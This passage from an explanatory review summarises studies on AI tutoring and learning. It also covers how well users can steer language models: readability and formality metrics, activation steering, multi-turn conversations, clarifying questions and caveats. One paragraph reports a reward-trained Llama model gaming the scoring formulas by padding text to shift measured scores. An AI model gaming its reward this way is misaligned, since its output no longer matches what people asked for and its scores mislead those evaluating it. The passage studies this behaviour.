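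Differences in study time could explain why Melumad and Yun found harm where Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. Melumad and Yun let people stop whenever they liked, and the chatbot users stopped sooner. In the essay experiment, both groups spent about the same time learning, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. People may therefore learn more per minute with a chatbot but less overall, because they use it to finish early. The subjects and the rewards also differed (the students' payment depended on their performance), so time is only one possible explanation.

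How effective an AI tutor looks can depend on what it is compared with. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study with 274 people, found that maths hints written by ChatGPT produced gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. Hints written by human tutors didn't produce significantly different gains from ChatGPT's. LearnLM led by 10 points over a pre-written hint but by 5.5 over a human tutor. Most learners who use a chatbot don't have a tutor available, so the relevant comparison for them is with a hint or a textbook.

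How long learning lasts matters too, and what people can do within the same hour is weak evidence of what they can do a month later. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, ten measured how much people learned, and only one met their strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others were about building or evaluating parts of a tutor and weren't designed to measure learning. Adak and colleagues also cite a study in which students had Khan Academy's AI tutor for an extended period, but access alone didn't lead to much real tutoring.

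Another review, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, gives less support to these explanations. It pooled trials and found that the effect did not differ significantly by study length or type of test. These factors may matter less than they seem to, or the available studies may be too similar or too noisy to reveal the difference, since few of them run for long.

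Eedi's *Launched* describes a much larger trial that Eedi has begun with Google DeepMind. It has 1,525 pupils in ten schools, lasts 12 weeks and uses another company's test to measure learning. The first trial couldn't measure the effect of months with only one kind of tutor, because the same pupils switched between human and AI tutors.

### Do learners know how much they have learned?

Surveys are cheaper than exams, and the registration for the new Eedi trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, points out that most published evaluations of AI tutors rely on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks. Satisfaction would be a fair substitute if it rose and fell with learning, but in these trials it often doesn't:

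| Learners | What they reported, against the comparison group | How they did without AI |
|---|---|---|
| School pupils with GPT Base | Learned about as much | Worse |
| School pupils with GPT Tutor | Did better | About the same |
| Students in the essay experiment | Enjoyed it 11% more | Better |
| Students with Harvard's AI tutor | Felt more engaged | Better |
| Chatbot users writing advice | Learned less | Weaker advice |

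The pupils in Turkey overestimated how much AI had helped them, whichever version they used. The people writing advice noticed that they had learned less, and Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI guessed its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it expected a bigger boost than it gave. Learners don't always misjudge AI's effect, but the survey answers alone could not have shown which groups did.

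*More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites another study, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a control group but scored lower on a test. One likely reason for such mismatches is that following a clear explanation feels much like being able to produce it. The trainee may follow the calculation "250 divided by 20 is 12.5" and still multiply next time.

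These all compare groups, so they don't show whether, among people using the same chatbot, the satisfied ones learn more. Only 27 pupils replied to the LearnLM survey, too few to answer this. They rated the helpfulness of chats with a tutor at 3.9 out of 5 and of hints at 3.6. To find out, a developer would have to give the same people both a survey and a later test.

### When an answer should teach

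Many people who ask a chatbot a question don't want a lesson, and that's fine. Melumad, whose experiments provide some of the main evidence for shallow learning, tells readers they can freely use AI for quick factual answers. Somebody converting a recipe from ounces to grams has no reason to practise the conversion, and a model that made them do so would be less useful. Even in maths lessons, the tutors overseeing LearnLM often had to stop it from asking questions.

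Language models are usually compared with calculators, which people are now mostly comfortable using for long division. *The calculator analogy* argues that the effect of calculators depended heavily on teaching and context, and expects language models to bring both larger benefits and larger risks. One reason for the larger risks is that a calculator is nearly always right about the sum it is given, while a language model can be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the subject will spot. The debugging result in the study of programmers is therefore worrying, because the people who relied on AI to write code were falling behind in the skill they would need to check it.

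Teaching value still matters when people prefer quick answers, because they can't weigh a loss they don't notice. The pupils with GPT Base got the answers they wanted and thought they had learned as much as everyone else. They might have chosen differently if they had seen their exam results first.

It seems reasonable to count teaching value when the person has said they want to learn, will have to do the task without the model, or is responsible for checking what the model produces. All three may apply to the trainee, who has a drug calculation exam coming up and a duty to notice if 12.5 should have been 6.25. When none applies, as with the person with the recipe, a study that marks an answer down for not teaching is measuring something the reader didn't need.

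The harder case is a trainee who needs a dose now but will need to calculate one later. The two programmers who got their code first and asked about it afterwards are an encouraging example, although two people are very little evidence. To evaluate a reply that gives the dose and then offers another problem to try, researchers would need to measure whether the trainee got the right dose in time and whether, a week later and without the chatbot, they can work out the next one.

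## Steerability: can users get the answer they ask for?

The trainee can settle part of this by saying which kind of help they want. If they write "Give me the dose, then set me another one", a steerable model does both. Many requests go less smoothly. Suppose the trainee asks for a simpler version of the syrup explanation to show the patient's parents. The new version has shorter words, but it is also chattier and leaves out the line about checking the label, neither of which the trainee asked for.

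### How far the answer lands from the request

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat requests and answers as points on a map. Each axis is a property of the text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the study uses four: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Simple formulas place each text on the map. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade that a text suits:

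grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

On the study's scale, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9, so a tenth of the scale is about one grade. The formality score rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

Say a teacher has a text about medicines at about grade 8 and wants it at grade 11 for older pupils, without making it any stiffer. The model gets it to grade 10 and makes it much more formal:

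| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wanted | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Written | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the text the teacher wanted and the text the model wrote:

steering error = √((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.8)²) = √0.10, or about 0.32

Chang and colleagues split this error in two. Miscalibration is how far the model fell short of the requested change, or overshot it, relative to the size of that change. (This has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence.) The teacher wanted a move of 0.3 and the model stopped 0.1 short:

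miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33

The other part is side effects, which the researchers call orthogonality. It compares the movement at right angles to the request with the whole distance that the text moved:

side effects = 0.3 / √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.3 / 0.36, or about 0.83

A score of 0 means that the text moved only along the requested line, and 1 means that none of the movement was along it. A text that moves equally far in the requested and unrequested directions scores 0.71, not 0.5, so the score can't be read as an ordinary percentage.

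A model can also get a high side-effect score without changing anything it shouldn't. If the teacher asks for a text that is 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder but no more formal, the text has moved at 45 degrees to the request, which also scores 0.71.

### What the tests found

The researchers took 64 passages from sources such as news articles, novels and Reddit posts, and set 32 goals for each. Every request named three of the four properties and used "slightly" or "much" for small or large changes. They spread the goals evenly over the map, so an unusual request, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as a common one.

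The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly fell with size, and the median for Llama 3.3 70B was still 0.718.

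Because each request named three properties, some of that 0.718 must come from models getting the balance among them wrong. Requests that changed reading difficulty but not formality give better evidence of real side effects. On these, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the harder texts more formal as well. Its median error was also higher when it was asked to move the two properties in opposite directions (0.535) than when it was asked to move them together (0.404). Difficult texts are usually formal, and the model does not reliably separate the two.

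The study also tested earlier GPT models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. All of these models are old by now, so it is unclear how large the problem is in current ones. The code is public, so rerunning the test would be fairly easy.

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, starting with better prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B detailed editing instructions, asked it to plan its edits first, or told it that it "MUST not change anything else". The best prompt cut the model's miscalibration to 0.444, but the side effects remained severe.

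Next they generated many drafts and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With only four drafts, the small Llama beat GPT-4.1's single attempt (0.404 against 0.429). Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the error by at most 0.031. A user would also have to read all the drafts, because users don't have the formulas used to pick the best one.

The last remedy was reinforcement learning, in which training rewarded the small Llama for a low steering error. This test was easier, with only two properties on the map and one change per request. The figures are averages:

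| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 drafts, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training more than halved the error but didn't reduce the side effects. However, the starting figure for side effects makes the untrained model look better than it was. Before training, the model copied out 13% of the texts unchanged, which counts as having no side effects, but it stopped doing this after training. The untrained model's miscalibration was also close to 1.0, the score a model would get for never changing anything.

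The researchers also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests to move difficulty and formality together and requests to move them apart. In the published averages, the gap closed mainly because side effects on the easier requests to move them together rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on requests to move them apart barely changed (0.330 to 0.317).

The model partly learned to game the scoring formulas. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model wrote that someone was "totally getting roasted" and padded the text with adverbs and interjections. The padding stretched the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, though few readers would call the new version harder. An LLM judge agreed with the formula about which of two texts was more formal only 73% of the time, so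 a small change in these scores may not reflect a difference that readers would notice.

### Good answers that people can't reach

The experiment with many drafts showed that the small Llama could write better answers than it usually did. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, build a whole theory on this difference. A model's producible outputs are all those it could generate. Its reachable outputs are the ones that a person with a goal can actually get out of it. The loss to the user is the sum of two gaps:

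best imaginable − what the user gets = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

Suppose the ideal explanation for the parents would score 10 out of 10, the best one the model could write would score 9, and the trainee ends up with a 6. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3. A more capable model could close the producibility gap and still leave the trainee with a 6. Conversely, a model that can write only one answer has no steerability gap, however poor that answer is.

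To measure the second gap alone, the researchers had a model generate something and then asked people to get the same model to produce it again, so the goal was certain to be within the model's range. In the main study, 277 people had five attempts to reproduce images from ten image generators. Other people rated the results as unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

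Part of that improvement was luck. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each person's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the images. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved.

In the smaller text version, five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had rewritten news headlines in various styles, and 62 people tried to get the same rewrites. Raters said they would be very satisfied with the result only 17% of the time, and people's last attempts were not reliably better than their first. The rules made the task harder than ordinary use, because participants couldn't use words that were in the goal headline but not in the original. A trainee with a phrase in mind can just type it. But the task was also easier in one way, because participants could see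 the headline they were aiming for, while most users have only a vague idea of what they want.

People steered images more successfully when the researchers trained the system to suggest useful variations and let them choose between these instead of rewriting the prompt. The final image then beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. Recognising the right version is often easier than describing it. A chatbot could similarly offer the parents' explanation in two or three versions and ask which is closest.

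### Standing instructions, presets and sliders

Chatbots give users several controls besides the message box. With custom instructions, users write their preferences once ("I'm a nursing student, so show the formula") and the chatbot applies them to later conversations. Users can also choose a preset personality instead of writing their own instructions. In November 2025, OpenAI's presets for ChatGPT included Professional, Candid and Quirky.

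How far a principle in the system prompt moves a model depends on the model and on the direction. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put principles such as "Peace is extremely important" in the system prompt and asked the model whether it would say various things. Their index measures how much closer the answers moved to one extreme, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. If a model gives agreeable answers 70% of the time by default and 90% with the principle, the index is roughly (0.3 − 0.1)/1 = 0.2. It can't go above 0.3 here, because the model already gave agreeable answers 70% of the time.

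On average, a single principle moved Llama 3 8B by 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.16. More principles usually moved the answers further, but not always. The test covered six small models, and a yes-or-no answer about what a model would say is only a proxy for how it writes. But a default manner that resists steering would explain why some users feel that their instructions gradually lose effect. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes the resistance to the training that makes models helpful and harmless, which also pushes them towards one accommodating manner that they often keep when a user wants something else.

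Sliders may give users finer control. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that finds the ways drafts of a text could vary and gives the writer a slider for each, so they can make the text warmer and shorter at the same time. The tool then highlights every word that changed, which helps users notice unintended changes. A trainee who moved the "simpler" slider, for example, would see the sentence about the label struck through.

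DimSteer's sliders don't rewrite the prompt. They use activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. The usual recipe is to run the model on texts that have a quality and texts that lack it, take the difference between the average internal states, and add a multiple of that difference as the model generates each word:

new state = old state + strength × difference

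The hard part is choosing how strongly to steer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million answers with three small models and sorted them into too little steering, success and too much steering. When the aim was to include emojis, a plain answer counted as too little and rows of emojis with no answer counted as too much. As the strength rose, the success rate climbed and then fell, and the best setting differed widely between qualities and models. Overall success was only 11% to 23%, although that seems to include many settings that were obviously too weak or too strong. Simple formatting, such as emojis or capitals, was harder to steer than discourse habits or a persona. A 0-to-10 slider would therefore behave quite differently for different qualities unless the developer adjusted each scale.

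The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal states during the first few words. It was moderately accurate even for qualities it wasn't trained on, so a tool could abandon a bad setting early instead of showing the user a ruined draft.

It isn't clear that steering a model through its internals works better than prompting it. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared methods on three models in five areas, including instruction following and reasoning. No method was consistently best, prompting remained a strong baseline, and gains in the target behaviour sometimes came with lower accuracy. Asking a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes routinely checking for such side effects by running the steered and unsteered model on the same prompts and comparing language quality, general ability and safety.

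### Asking for two things at once

Real requests often combine qualities, as when the trainee wants an explanation that is both clear and polite. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested whether models could set two such qualities separately. They asked for one quality at each of five levels, from none to the maximum, and had GPT-4.1 rank the five results. A correlation of 1 means that the results came out in the requested order, and 0 means that the order had nothing to do with the request. Then they repeated the test while also asking for a second quality, at a level chosen at random. These are the results for short stories, with the quality alone first and with the second request added after the slash:

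| Quality (second request) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.92 |

Every figure fell, though for Qwen3 most of the drops were small. Clarity fell most. The judge, GPT-4.1, may have caused part of this by rating polite texts as clearer than rude ones. But the drops were nearly as large when the second quality stayed at the same level in all five texts, which made the judge less likely to confuse the two qualities. In that case, the correlation for Gemma's clarity was 0.35.

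Training can help models follow combinations of instructions. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) compressed instructions such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words" into single trained symbols, then trained another symbol that means "and". The "and" symbol worked with pairs of instructions that hadn't appeared in its training, and with three instructions at once. The trained symbols beat written instructions, and using both together worked better still. All the instructions were ones that a program can check, such as length, language or capital letters, so the result may not carry over to clarity or warmth. Some pairs are also awkward for anyone to follow, such as German in title case, because German already capitalizes every noun.

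People direct a system better when they have some idea of how it works. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza et al., 2012) showed this with a music recommender that users could adjust, after explaining to some participants how it chose songs. The participants whose understanding improved most during the study were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. A music recommender is much simpler than a language model, but the finding fits the image experiment, where people's rewording achieved only about twice as much as blind changes. If the trainee knew, for instance, that asking for "simpler" tends to make an answer chattier too, they could ask for short words and a neutral tone.

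### When the request arrives in pieces

People rarely put everything into one message. The trainee might ask "how many mL do I draw up?", add the dose in a second message and the strength of the syrup in a third. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects performance. They split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and summarising into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

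Each model ran every instruction ten times. The score in the best runs, which reflects the models' ability, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the same trainee typing the same three messages might get the right dose one day and a wrong one the next.

The main cause seems to be answering too early. If the model assumes a syrup of 200 mg per 5 mL when it replies to the second message, it will answer 6.25 mL, and that figure stays in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too much on their earlier attempts, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. The problem appeared with only two messages, and reasoning models did no better than the others, perhaps because their replies were a third longer.

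Repeating the facts helped somewhat. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model got the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

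In the second and last rows, the model gets the same list of facts, but in the last row the old conversation is still there, and the score is 14 to 18 points lower. So when a chat has gone wrong, opening a new one and typing all the numbers together should work better for the trainee than another correction.

The simulated user gave out facts more sparingly than most people do, which made the task harder, but it also stayed on topic and eventually supplied everything, which made it easier. It never told the model that an answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how models absorb new information, but not how they respond to correction, which is also part of repairing a misunderstanding.

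Later work supports the view that models have the ability but fail to use it. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss in performance to models misreading what the user means, and report that a method aimed at this misreading significantly reduced the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would if given it all at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions. The training did not need a stronger model as a teacher, which matters because even frontier models still had the problem in May 2026.

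### Should the model ask first?

Models can ask about what the user left out instead of guessing. A question can improve the answer, but it also changes how carefully people read it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each decision came with firm requirements, such as having the lock in place within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

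| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions worked as intended, since fewer people needed to ask for something that suited them better. But people's acceptance of flawed answers rose almost as much as their acceptance of correct ones, so they were no better at telling the two apart. They missed mistakes most often on topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those answers unchanged, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Someone who had said they would fit the lock themselves got one they could fit, but didn't notice that it would arrive a week late.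 Ratings of trust in the assistant hardly differed, so a trust survey wouldn't have revealed the change.

Whether this trade is worth it depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 95 answers in 100 are correct. Based on the table, questions would lead people to accept about 14 more correct answers (15% of 95) and 0.65 more flawed ones (13% of 5). That is worth it for earbuds, but not when accepting a wrong answer is more than about 22 times as harmful as needlessly querying a right one, which is easy to imagine for a child's medicine. This estimate leaves out any mistakes that the questions prevent, because the researchers kept the number of flawed answers the same in both groups.

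For the syrup, most of the benefit could come from preventing mistakes. Zheng and colleagues' questions were about taste, but "What strength is on the label?" is about a fact, and the trainee has to pick up the bottle to answer it. The model can then begin its reply with the numbers it used: "For 250 mg, from 100 mg in 5 mL: 12.5 mL." The trainee can compare these numbers with the prescription and find them in one place if the conversation continues.

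### When a user asks for the doubts to be left out

With perfect steerability, the trainee could write "stop telling me to check things, just answer" and never see another caveat. Many people would like that. In the medical search experiment, the hedges that helped people most also made them less keen to use the system again.

A model can often leave out hedges and warnings on request without misleading the reader. The syrup calculation needs no "I think", and a pharmacist who has read the warning about labels a hundred times loses nothing if the model omits it. Refusing such a request would be the kind of paternalism that both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to avoid. But when the model is unsure, as when the trainee asks it to recall the syrup's strength, leaving out "probably" changes what the reader will believe. Anthropic's rule that Claude should convey no more confidence than it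 has grounds for would forbid that.

There is a reasonable argument for complying even then. On Grice's account, a bare answer implies certainty only because listeners assume a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any doubt. Someone who has just written "I know you might be wrong, give me your best guess" has set that assumption aside, so a bare "100 mg per 5 mL" won't mislead them.

The argument is weaker for settings than for single requests. People write a custom instruction and forget it, and months later it applies to a question they never had in mind, as with Gemini's omissions after it had stored a preference for brief answers. A sensible limit is therefore to let users decide how the model words its doubts, how short to keep them and where to put them, but to let a standing instruction remove them only when little depends on the answer. When a wrong answer could hurt someone,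 the model should treat "no caveats" as a request for short ones.

A short caveat is also worth keeping because other people may read the answer. The trainee may copy the strength into a handover note for the night nurse, who never agreed to accept a best guess. "Probably 100 mg per 5 mL, not checked" is only three words longer than the figure alone, and it still makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the chat.
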